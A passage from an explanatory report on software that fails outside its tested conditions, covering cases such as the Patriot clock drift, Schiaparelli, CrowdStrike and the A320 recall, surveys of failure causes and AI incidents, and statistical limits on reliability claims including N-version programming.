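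The slow clock mattered because the Patriot's software converted time in two different ways. As the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992, programmers had added a more precise conversion to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles, but they had not used it everywhere it was needed. The prediction depended on the difference between two times. If both had been a third of a second late, the difference would still have been almost exactly right, but the software sometimes subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, so the whole error remained. An incomplete update similarly left old and new code in use together at Knight Capital.

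Two weeks before the attack, Israel reported to the army that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The range gate had shifted by 20 percent, and the Patriot would lose a target once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, GAO calculated that this would take about 20 hours. Army officials changed the software, but they assumed other users did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long" run times without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

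Engineers could easily have tested this in a laboratory by setting the clock's count to 3,600,000, its value after 100 hours, and feeding the radar software a simulated Scud. They would have seen the result within minutes. They would have needed to treat running time as something that could vary, but not to suspect the arithmetic. It is less certain that a working battery would have saved the barracks, because experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed during the war.

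### Schiaparelli and the spin that lasted too long

ESA's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016 to test landing technology. About three minutes after it entered the atmosphere, its parachute opened and the lander began to rotate much faster than its designers had expected. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, this briefly "saturated" the inertial measurement unit, which measured the lander's rotation. The rotation rate was higher than the instrument could report.

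The designers had planned for saturation, but ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), found that they expected the saturation warning to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about a second. During that time, the navigation software calculated as if the lander were turning at the highest rate the instrument could measure. It kept adding up this rotation until its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down in the software's calculations.

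This did no damage until the radar began measuring the distance to the ground. Radar measures along a slanting line, so the software multiplied the distance by the cosine of the angle between that line and the vertical. For a lander hanging straight down, the cosine is 1 and the height equals the distance. At 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 kilometres would become a height of about −3.6 kilometres, far below the surface.

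The software then acted as if the lander was about to touch down. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that the software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters briefly and switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up. It hit the surface at about 150 metres a second, according to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*.

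Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* lists the board's four root causes: a parachute model that predicted much gentler motion than occurred, poor handling of the saturated sensor, weak fault detection and recovery, and poor management of subcontractors and hardware acceptance. The subcontracting problem matters here because the project accepted the instrument without a record of how long the saturation warning actually lasted.

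ESA could reproduce the failure in a computer simulation afterwards, as the Ariane board had done. But unlike Ariane's engineers, who knew the planned trajectory, Schiaparelli's engineers mispredicted how their craft would move, so more simulations with the same parachute model would have repeated the mistake. They needed to test conditions the model did not predict, for instance by making the instrument report saturation for a full second, which was feasible but would have required them to doubt their predictions.

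The inquiry thought Schiaparelli might still have landed safely if its software had had other safeguards against bad data. During the flight, the software could have rejected any height below ground, because a lander hanging from a parachute cannot be underground. Knight's router also lacked a simple check on its orders.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. In 2024 customers could delay new versions of the program, but the company sent small files of detection rules to everyone at once. On 19 July that year, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

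The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Each rule had 21 fields, and the software was supposed to compare each field with a piece of data from the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two components. The one that checked new rules before release expected 21 pieces of data, but the one that applied the rules on customers' machines received only 20.

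The mismatch had no effect for five months because of wildcards. A wildcard in a field matches anything, so the software doesn't need to check the corresponding data. CrowdStrike's tests all had a wildcard in the last field, and so did the first rules it released, between March and April. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the July file was the first with something other than a wildcard in that field. The software tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

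The earlier rules had worked on millions of machines, but every one of those machines had skipped the last field, so their success was not evidence that the field worked. Testing that field once with an ordinary value would have revealed the fault, as would installing the July file on one Windows computer before release. SC Magazine UK reported that CrowdStrike acknowledged the missing test as a factor.

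CrowdStrike said this particular failure could not happen again, and it added tests without wildcards and a check on the length of the list. It also began releasing rule files in stages. The faulty file crashed machines as soon as they loaded it, so releasing it to even a small first group would have given a clear warning. Staging could do little for Knight Capital, because the orders that triggered its fault had not begun during its rollout.

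CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July. The company withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but many machines could no longer start normally and needed repair by hand. The report's technical explanation is credible because outside researchers could examine the crash records on affected machines, although CrowdStrike had an interest in how the report read, since customers were threatening to sue.

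### The A320 recall and the solar explanation

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes the NTSB's records. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

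Attention soon turned to the A320's two elevator aileron computers, which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The French notice, which relies on preliminary information from the United States, suggests that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one computer to the other.

After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. For most aircraft this meant going back to the previous software. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US-registered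 aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work and $255 per aircraft, not counting parts.

Radiation can disturb a computer. A single high-energy particle passing through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. If the altered bit belongs to an important number, the computer may send a wrong command. The word "intense" is doubtful, though. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found it "somewhat puzzling" because the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude that day. Their model showed a large increase in radiation on 11 November, almost two weeks later.

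This does not rule out a particle as the cause. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time, and the space physicist Matthew Owens told Astronomy that they can occasionally cause the same problems. Airbus's statement can also be read as a claim about what radiation could do to the computers, not about what happened on this flight.

Solar radiation is Airbus's explanation, and neither the NTSB nor the European regulator, EASA, has adopted it as a finding. The NTSB says only that Airbus had identified a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case an uncommanded movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

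Older software could help against radiation because software can limit the effects of a particle strike, even though it cannot prevent one. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) described how he and his colleagues protected the landing-gear software of another Airbus, the A380. They kept three copies of each critical value, so that if a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others. Daniels suspected that the A320 update had added a function without enough protection of this kind and without a cross-check by another computer, but he made clear that this was a guess, because Airbus had released no further details.

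Going back to the earlier A320 software was safer than Knight Capital's rollback because that software had already flown in the same conditions. Knight restored old code while new orders were still triggering it.

Ordinary test flights might never have exposed a fault like this. Astronomy compared the incident with a Qantas flight in 2008, when a different type of computer sent false data and the aircraft pitched down violently. Investigators considered radiation a possible trigger. The Qantas incident was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours with that software, equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for about 3,200 years. Engineers can instead change bits deliberately in a laboratory and watch how the software responds. Without knowing whether anyone did this for the A320 update, or which faults they tried, outsiders cannot say that the aircraft was operating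 outside tested conditions.

### Comparing the eight cases

In the table below, a feasible test is one that engineers could have run beforehand with equipment they had or could reasonably have built. The answers benefit from hindsight, and some of the classifications are debatable. CrowdStrike's failure counts as a new environment because the software received a new kind of input, but the mismatch between two components made that input dangerous.

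| Case | How it left the tested range | Would a feasible test have caught the fault? | Fit with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | New environment: a faster rocket | Yes. The real guidance units with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory | Good |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | People, and a new combination: an existing sensor now drove MCAS | Probably. Airline pilots in a simulator with a false sensor reading | Good, though Boeing already had some evidence of slow reactions |
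| Knight Capital, 2012 | Configuration: old code on one of eight servers | Yes. One order to the altered function, or a check of all the installed servers | Good |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | New combination: reused software with fewer interlocks. People: quick corrections | Probably for the Tyler fault, doubtful for the Yakima one | Poor in part: the Yakima fault was an ordinary programming error |
| Patriot, 1991 | Duration, and a new environment: faster targets | Yes. A simulated Scud with the clock set to 100 hours | Good |
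| Schiaparelli, 2016 | New environment: stronger rotation under the parachute | Yes, but only if testers went beyond their own predictions | Fairly good: the tests relied on a wrong model |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | New environment: a real value in a field that had held only wildcards | Yes. One rule without a wildcard, or one trial installation | Good |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Not established. Possibly a new combination of software and hardware exposed to radiation | Unknown. Deliberate bit changes might have caught it | Poor: the cause and the earlier tests are not public |

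## Surveys of software failures: how common the pattern is

Six of the eight failures compared above fit the pattern well or fairly well, but famous failures are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Researchers have also studied collections of failures, ranging from five spacecraft losses to 1,901 AI incidents. They mostly sorted the failures by cause, such as a missing requirement or faulty code, and did not record whether each system was outside its tested range at the time. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how common the pattern is.

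### Missing and mistaken requirements

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 were safety-related, meaning they could have had serious or catastrophic effects. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her 1993 paper, describes how she traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

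About half of the safety-related errors (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo) were in functions that existed but behaved wrongly. The rest included wrong limits, mismatches with other parts of the spacecraft, and missing operations. The missing operation was often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Mismatches mostly came from poor communication between teams. The main human mistake behind the other faults was failing to recognise or understand what the software had to do, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing.

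Testers caught all these errors before the software was in use. Lutz's figures therefore describe what integration and system tests find, and the errors those tests miss could be different.

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found a similar emphasis among incidents that happened in use. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 incidents involving control system failures, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks them down by primary cause. Inadequate specification accounts for 44 percent, changes after the system entered service for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, and installation for 6 percent.

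HSE used these incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had reason to choose instructive ones. The analysis also dates from 1995. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share due to specification could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent. Neither of the two largest categories matches the pattern exactly, because a system can end up outside its tested range through a later change or through a specification that left out a condition from the start.

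Leveson (2004), in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared the official reports on five losses, including Ariane 5. She thought that in at least four, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. The possible exception was a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered an incorrect constant. Five accidents are too few to give a reliable percentage, and Leveson criticized several of the reports for blaming software without investigating how the project had developed it.

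Prokop (2023), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, analysed a larger set of 55 incidents since 1962, nearly all in aerospace. Two NASA teams had collected every case they could document credibly. Prokop judged that extra code, such as code to handle an unanticipated situation, could have averted 40 percent of the incidents. She attributed only 18 percent to ordinary programming mistakes.

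Prokop also classed 16 percent of the incidents as "unknown-unknowns", which engineers could not reasonably have discovered beforehand. She included the 737 MAX among these, although Boeing's engineers had asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS. She classed Ariane 5 as a programming mistake, whereas Leveson blamed its requirements. Prokop acknowledged that her categories were subjective and relied on hindsight. With 55 incidents, moving one from one category to another changes each category's share by almost two percentage points.

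### Tests that repeat the mistake

The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, probably failed because of a missing requirement. Its leg sensors tended to give a brief false signal of touchdown when the legs unfolded. Some engineers knew this, but it was not in the software requirements, so testers working from them had no reason to check for it. The software most likely registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

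Testers can also make the same mistake as the programmers. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter the same year because ground software gave thruster data in English units instead of metric. According to Leveson, the engineers had checked the software's output against hand calculations that contained the same error. Repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

These cases support the view that more testing against the same requirements cannot reveal a fault in those requirements. Testing in general can still help find such faults, since the errors in Lutz's study came to light in tests. When engineers run the assembled system in realistic conditions, they can see it do something dangerous even if no document forbids it. The Titan rocket's tests used default constants. The equipment could have run the real ones, but the engineers had lost this knowledge as companies merged.

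Leveson was wary of blaming accidents on poor testing, because it is always easy to think of a test afterwards that would have caught the problem. But she criticised all five projects for not following the principle of testing a spacecraft as it will fly.

### Errors the software noticed and handled badly

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about programs that store and process data across many computers. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures from the developers' records for five such programs, about 40 from each. Two researchers examined each failure separately before agreeing on its classification. Because the sample was random, the study's percentages are a better guide to reported failures than those from the accident surveys, at least for programs of this kind.

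Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92 percent of these, the program had detected a less serious error and then handled it badly.

When a program hits an error, such as failing to reach another computer, code called an error handler determines how the program responds. A sensible handler might try again. In one failure, developers had written a handler to shut a computer down if it was running the wrong software version, but the handler did the same for every other error, so one brief fault shut down all the computers that stored data. In another, the developers had left a "TODO" note where the recovery code should have been, and the failure disrupted a cluster of 4,000 computers.

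Trivial mistakes like these caused 35 percent of the catastrophic failures. In another 23 percent, the error handler was so wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the fault. Yuan and colleagues thought simple tests or reviews could have prevented both groups, which together make up 58 percent of the failures. In a further 34 percent, handlers failed in situations the developers had not anticipated. In one case, a computer with faulty memory reported that healthy data was corrupt, and the system accepted the report and marked the data as lost for everyone.

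The 58 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points because it rests on only 48 failures. Of those, 21 occurred in one program, HBase. Although each test is simple, testing every error handler would be a large job, since the nine programs that the researchers later examined contained 36,745 of them.

Yuan and colleagues showed that people can find such faults beforehand, without knowing which ones will cause trouble. They built a tool that scans a program for the trivial mistakes and ran it on the latest versions of those nine programs. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, along with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the problems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Many of the faults might never have caused any trouble.

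### How ordinary failures escape testing

The same 198 failures suggest how programs leave their tested range in everyday use. In 77 percent, the failure required more than one event, and the order of the events usually mattered. Developers had heavily tested most of the individual events, such as reading or writing a file. Configuration changes played a part in 23 percent of failures, and most of those changes were valid and switched on features people may rarely use. Some failures appeared only in systems that had been running for a long time.

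Most software failures probably happen outside tested conditions, partly for the trivial reason that faults that tests trigger are usually fixed before release, so those that remain are mostly ones that no test triggered. Yuan and colleagues found that 74 percent of the failures they studied were certain to occur whenever the right events happened in the right order. Testers would have found these faults before release if they had run those sequences and checked the results properly.

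Almost all the failures could occur on three computers or fewer, and a unit test, which checks a small part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent of them. Developers therefore did not need a copy of a customer's huge system to reproduce these failures, but they did need to think of the right sequence of events, which is much harder before a failure than after it.

### Requirements or neglected tests

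Leveson wanted a safety analysis whenever a project reuses software in a new system, and thought testing alone was inadequate. Yuan and colleagues wanted developers to review their error handlers, scan them automatically and design tests that reach each one.

The surveys' evidence conflicts less than their advice does, because they cover different stages of a failure. Yuan and colleagues examined where the program could have stopped an error from spreading, while Lutz and Leveson examined why people had built the wrong thing. The 92 percent and the 44 percent therefore measure different quantities. If a handler is empty because nobody specified what it should do, the failure counts as bad error handling in one survey and as a missing requirement in the other.

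The surveys' results probably also differ because they covered different types of system. A data program has thousands of error handlers that developers may never have run, while a spacecraft faces physical conditions that its engineers may have misunderstood. No survey classified the same sample of failures both ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the way failures were classified.

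Simple tests of error handling would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. Like the programs in Yuan's study, its guidance units detected an error and handled it badly, but their specification required them to respond that way. A tester who deliberately triggered an error would have seen the unit stop and passed it. Running an error handler exposes behaviour that nobody intended, but when the behaviour is intended and dangerous, someone also has to ask whether it makes sense for a rocket in flight.

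### Coding the causes of AI incidents

Collections of AI incidents are now much larger than the older engineering surveys, but they contain less about causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used two language models to classify 1,901 incidents by features including the type of risk, the people affected and the organisations that provided or deployed the system. Researchers can use these classifications to compare incidents with what companies disclose, but not to determine why a system failed or what its developer had tested.

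*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) comes closer to showing how common the pattern is. It used reports of 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each incident one primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly behind the harm. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice at the end of a very long conversation, a label such as "unsafe answer" would be accurate but would not show whether the developer had tested only short conversations. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) allowed more than one category for each of 874 incidents, which loses less information but still depends on what the reports contain.

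Those reports are often news articles, and journalists rarely have access to a developer's test records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that researchers need more than public information to identify causes precisely. For example, they might need to know whether a company's instructions to the people rating a model's answers biased its training. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent" and warns that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

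The closest counterpart to the older surveys is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which classifies the symptoms, root causes and fixes of service incidents, drawing on discussions among the engineers who handled them. The researchers' agreement score on root causes was 0.93 out of 1, so the categories were at least clear enough to apply consistently. But such records probably miss many of the harms reported in the news, because a cloud service can run normally while its model gives a dangerous answer.

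### The successful uses that nobody counted

None of these surveys gives the chance that a tested system will fail in new conditions, because they count failures but not how often people used the systems in those conditions. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures in a survey happened outside the tested range. If people used the systems outside that range 400 times, the chance of failure was one in ten. If they did so 4 million times, it was one in 100,000.

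Comparing the risk of new and tested conditions also requires counting how often the software was used in each. Suppose 60 failures came from 60 million uses within the tested range, and the other 40 came from 4 million uses outside it. The new conditions would have produced fewer failures, but their failure rate would be ten times as high, at ten per million uses instead of one.

Yuan and colleagues recognised this problem in their own results. Their study did not include the many errors that programs handled correctly, so the 92 percent figure does not mean that most error handlers are faulty.

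The same gap affects arguments about reuse. Leveson wrote that safe use in another environment "provides no information" about safety in the current one, because safety depends on the system around the software. The warning is sound but too strong if taken literally, because the earlier record is some evidence about any conditions the two environments share. To learn how much evidence a good record usually provides, researchers would need to know how often reused software works in its new setting, but successful reuse doesn't lead to an inquiry.

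Knight Capital's seven years without trouble and the months in which CrowdStrike's first rules ran smoothly would not count as successes, because nothing had yet used the faulty function or field. A useful record would have to include which conditions each use tested, as well as whether anything went wrong.

Airlines' audits of normal flights show that an industry can collect this kind of information. Their observers know what a threat to a flight looks like, but software teams would first have to write down the range of conditions they have tested. Otherwise they could not tell when a user had gone outside it.

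## Statistical limits on what a failure-free record proves

Even if a software team records its tested range and logs every successful use, the log supports only a limited claim about how often the system fails, and no claim about conditions absent from the log.

### Three divided by the number of trials

The lift described earlier completed 10,000 test trips without a fault. This analysis assumes that every trip has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trips are independent, meaning one trip's result does not affect another's. A single trip then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n trips in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

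If the lift failed on one trip in 1,000, a run of 10,000 good trips would have a probability of about one in 22,000, so the record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If it failed on one trip in 10,000, the same run would have a probability of 37 percent, so the record hardly counts against that rate. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

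(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability. For the lift it is 3/10,000, or about one trip in 3,300. A less reliable lift would have produced a failure-free record this long less than 5 percent of the time. That does not mean the lift has a 95 percent chance of being this reliable.

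For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. They wanted to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000, and 4.6/5,000 is just under that.

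The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. A reactor's shutdown computer nearly meets these conditions, because it restarts from the same state after each shutdown and the right response is nearly always to shut down. Other systems carry state over from one run to the next, as the Patriot's clock did. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between test results can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

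### One failure in a billion hours

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

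By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One copy would have to run continuously for about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies would need about 342 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single copy of software meeting this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

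Engineers can try to shorten testing by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug was removed, but on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

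The wait is so long because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units during testing, which is less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

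Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run for a time T without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of T/(T + t) of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of another million. It would need to run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

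Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their strict target takes only 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot speed up its tests in the same way.

Such reliability may still be attainable. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argued that engineers who achieve ultra-high reliability cannot know they have done so until the product has been in use for a very long time.

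Standards bodies have responded in different ways. Aviation guidance quoted by Littlewood and Strigini set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method gave trustworthy enough results, and relied on good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, though the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

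### Adding up the conditions

So far, the conditions of use have stayed the same. To see what happens when they change, divide the system's use into separate conditions. Let w₁ be the share of use that falls under condition 1 and p₁ the probability of failure in that condition, and so on. The overall probability of failure is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The list of shares is called the operational profile. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended using it to guide development and testing. In an example for a telephone service, Musa (1999) assigned 18 percent of use to answered voice calls without a pager, 17 percent to unanswered ones and 15 percent to faxes.

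A condition that the tests leave out still has a share of use, but the tests give no information about its probability of failure, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests without a failure, and the tested conditions cover 99 percent of use. The 3/n rule limits the failure probability in those conditions to 0.3 percent. In the missing 1 percent of use, the system might fail every time. The overall bound is therefore

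0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.013

or 1.3 percent. More than three-quarters of this comes from the untested 1 percent of use. If the team runs a million clean tests in the same conditions, the bound falls only to just over 1 percent, and no number of further tests can take it below that.

The team could instead move ten of its original 1,000 tests to the missing condition. The tests would then match the operational profile. If all 1,000 still succeeded, the bound would drop to about 0.3 percent, a larger reduction than 999,000 extra tests of the familiar conditions would give.

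Familiar conditions can also become more or less frequent. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of a system that faces five types of demand and has passed 3,000 tests without failure, divided among the types in the proportions the designers expect in use. The 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.1 percent. One type gets only six tests because the designers expect it to make up 0.2 percent of use. If it makes up 10.2 percent instead, the bound rises to 4 percent, although the system and its test results are unchanged.

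With 300 extra tests of the rare type, the bound would have risen only to about 0.2 percent. This is cheap protection against a wrong forecast, but somebody has to know that the type exists. (Experiments on AI models have measured how far performance drops when conditions change.)

### Ariane 4's record on an Ariane 5 trajectory

The same sum shows what Ariane 4's flights could establish about its guidance units. On Ariane 4, trajectories like Ariane 4's made up all of the use, and trajectories like Ariane 5's made up none. On Ariane 5 the shares were reversed:

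0 × p(Ariane 4 trajectory) + 1 × p(Ariane 5 trajectory)

Every successful Ariane 4 flight lowered the upper bound on the probability of failure under Ariane 4 conditions, but that bound did not apply to Ariane 5. Even a million such flights would have left the bound for Ariane 5 at 100 percent, and the actual probability was very close to that because of the overflow in the alignment software.

This calculation depends on treating the two trajectories as different conditions. If an engineer had classed both as "launches", the old record would have seemed to apply in full. Engineers cannot work out from the mathematics alone how finely to divide the conditions. They should separate uses in which the chance of failure differs, but they often do not know beforehand which features affect that chance. Horizontal velocity caused the overflow, for example, and the temperature of the launch pad probably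 had no effect on it.

One way around this is to adjust a reliability bound according to how much more often the new use runs each segment of code, as Bishop (2002) does in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. The adjustment helps when a new environment brings neglected code into use, as happened with Power Peg at Knight Capital. It would not have helped Ariane 5, because the conversion that failed had run on every Ariane 4 flight with smaller numbers.

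### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, engineers might run three different programs and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli worked through the arithmetic. If each program fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a majority failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

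Copies of the same program offer no such protection against a design error, as Ariane 5's two guidance units showed. N-version programming is meant to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write different programs from the same specification.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

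Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight of the programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for any of the shared faults.

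Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that each program independently fails on 1 percent of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1 percent of 1 percent of the hard inputs, which is one input in 100,000 overall. Joint failures are therefore ten times as common as expected, even if the programmers do not copy each other or make the same mistake.

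Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, which is an obvious objection to the experiment, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems and did not show N-version programming to be useless.

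Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They used several companies' models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points where the specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

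Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and they concluded that the method is useful. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. When two members of a group had made it, the group failed on the same 419 inputs as they did.

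Different programs are therefore better than identical ones, but nobody can justify multiplying their failure probabilities. Testing cannot easily show whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence implies. A 100-year test would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

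### Using earlier experience cautiously

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually also know other things, such as how similar products have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test record. But when the record is short, the conclusion depends mostly on what they believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini found that for an engineer to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the engineer must have almost believed that before the test began.

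A more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few judgements from the assessor rather than one exact starting belief. Its result is the lowest confidence given by any starting belief consistent with those judgements.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this to a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84 percent confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90 percent, about as much as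 120 more summer scenarios would.

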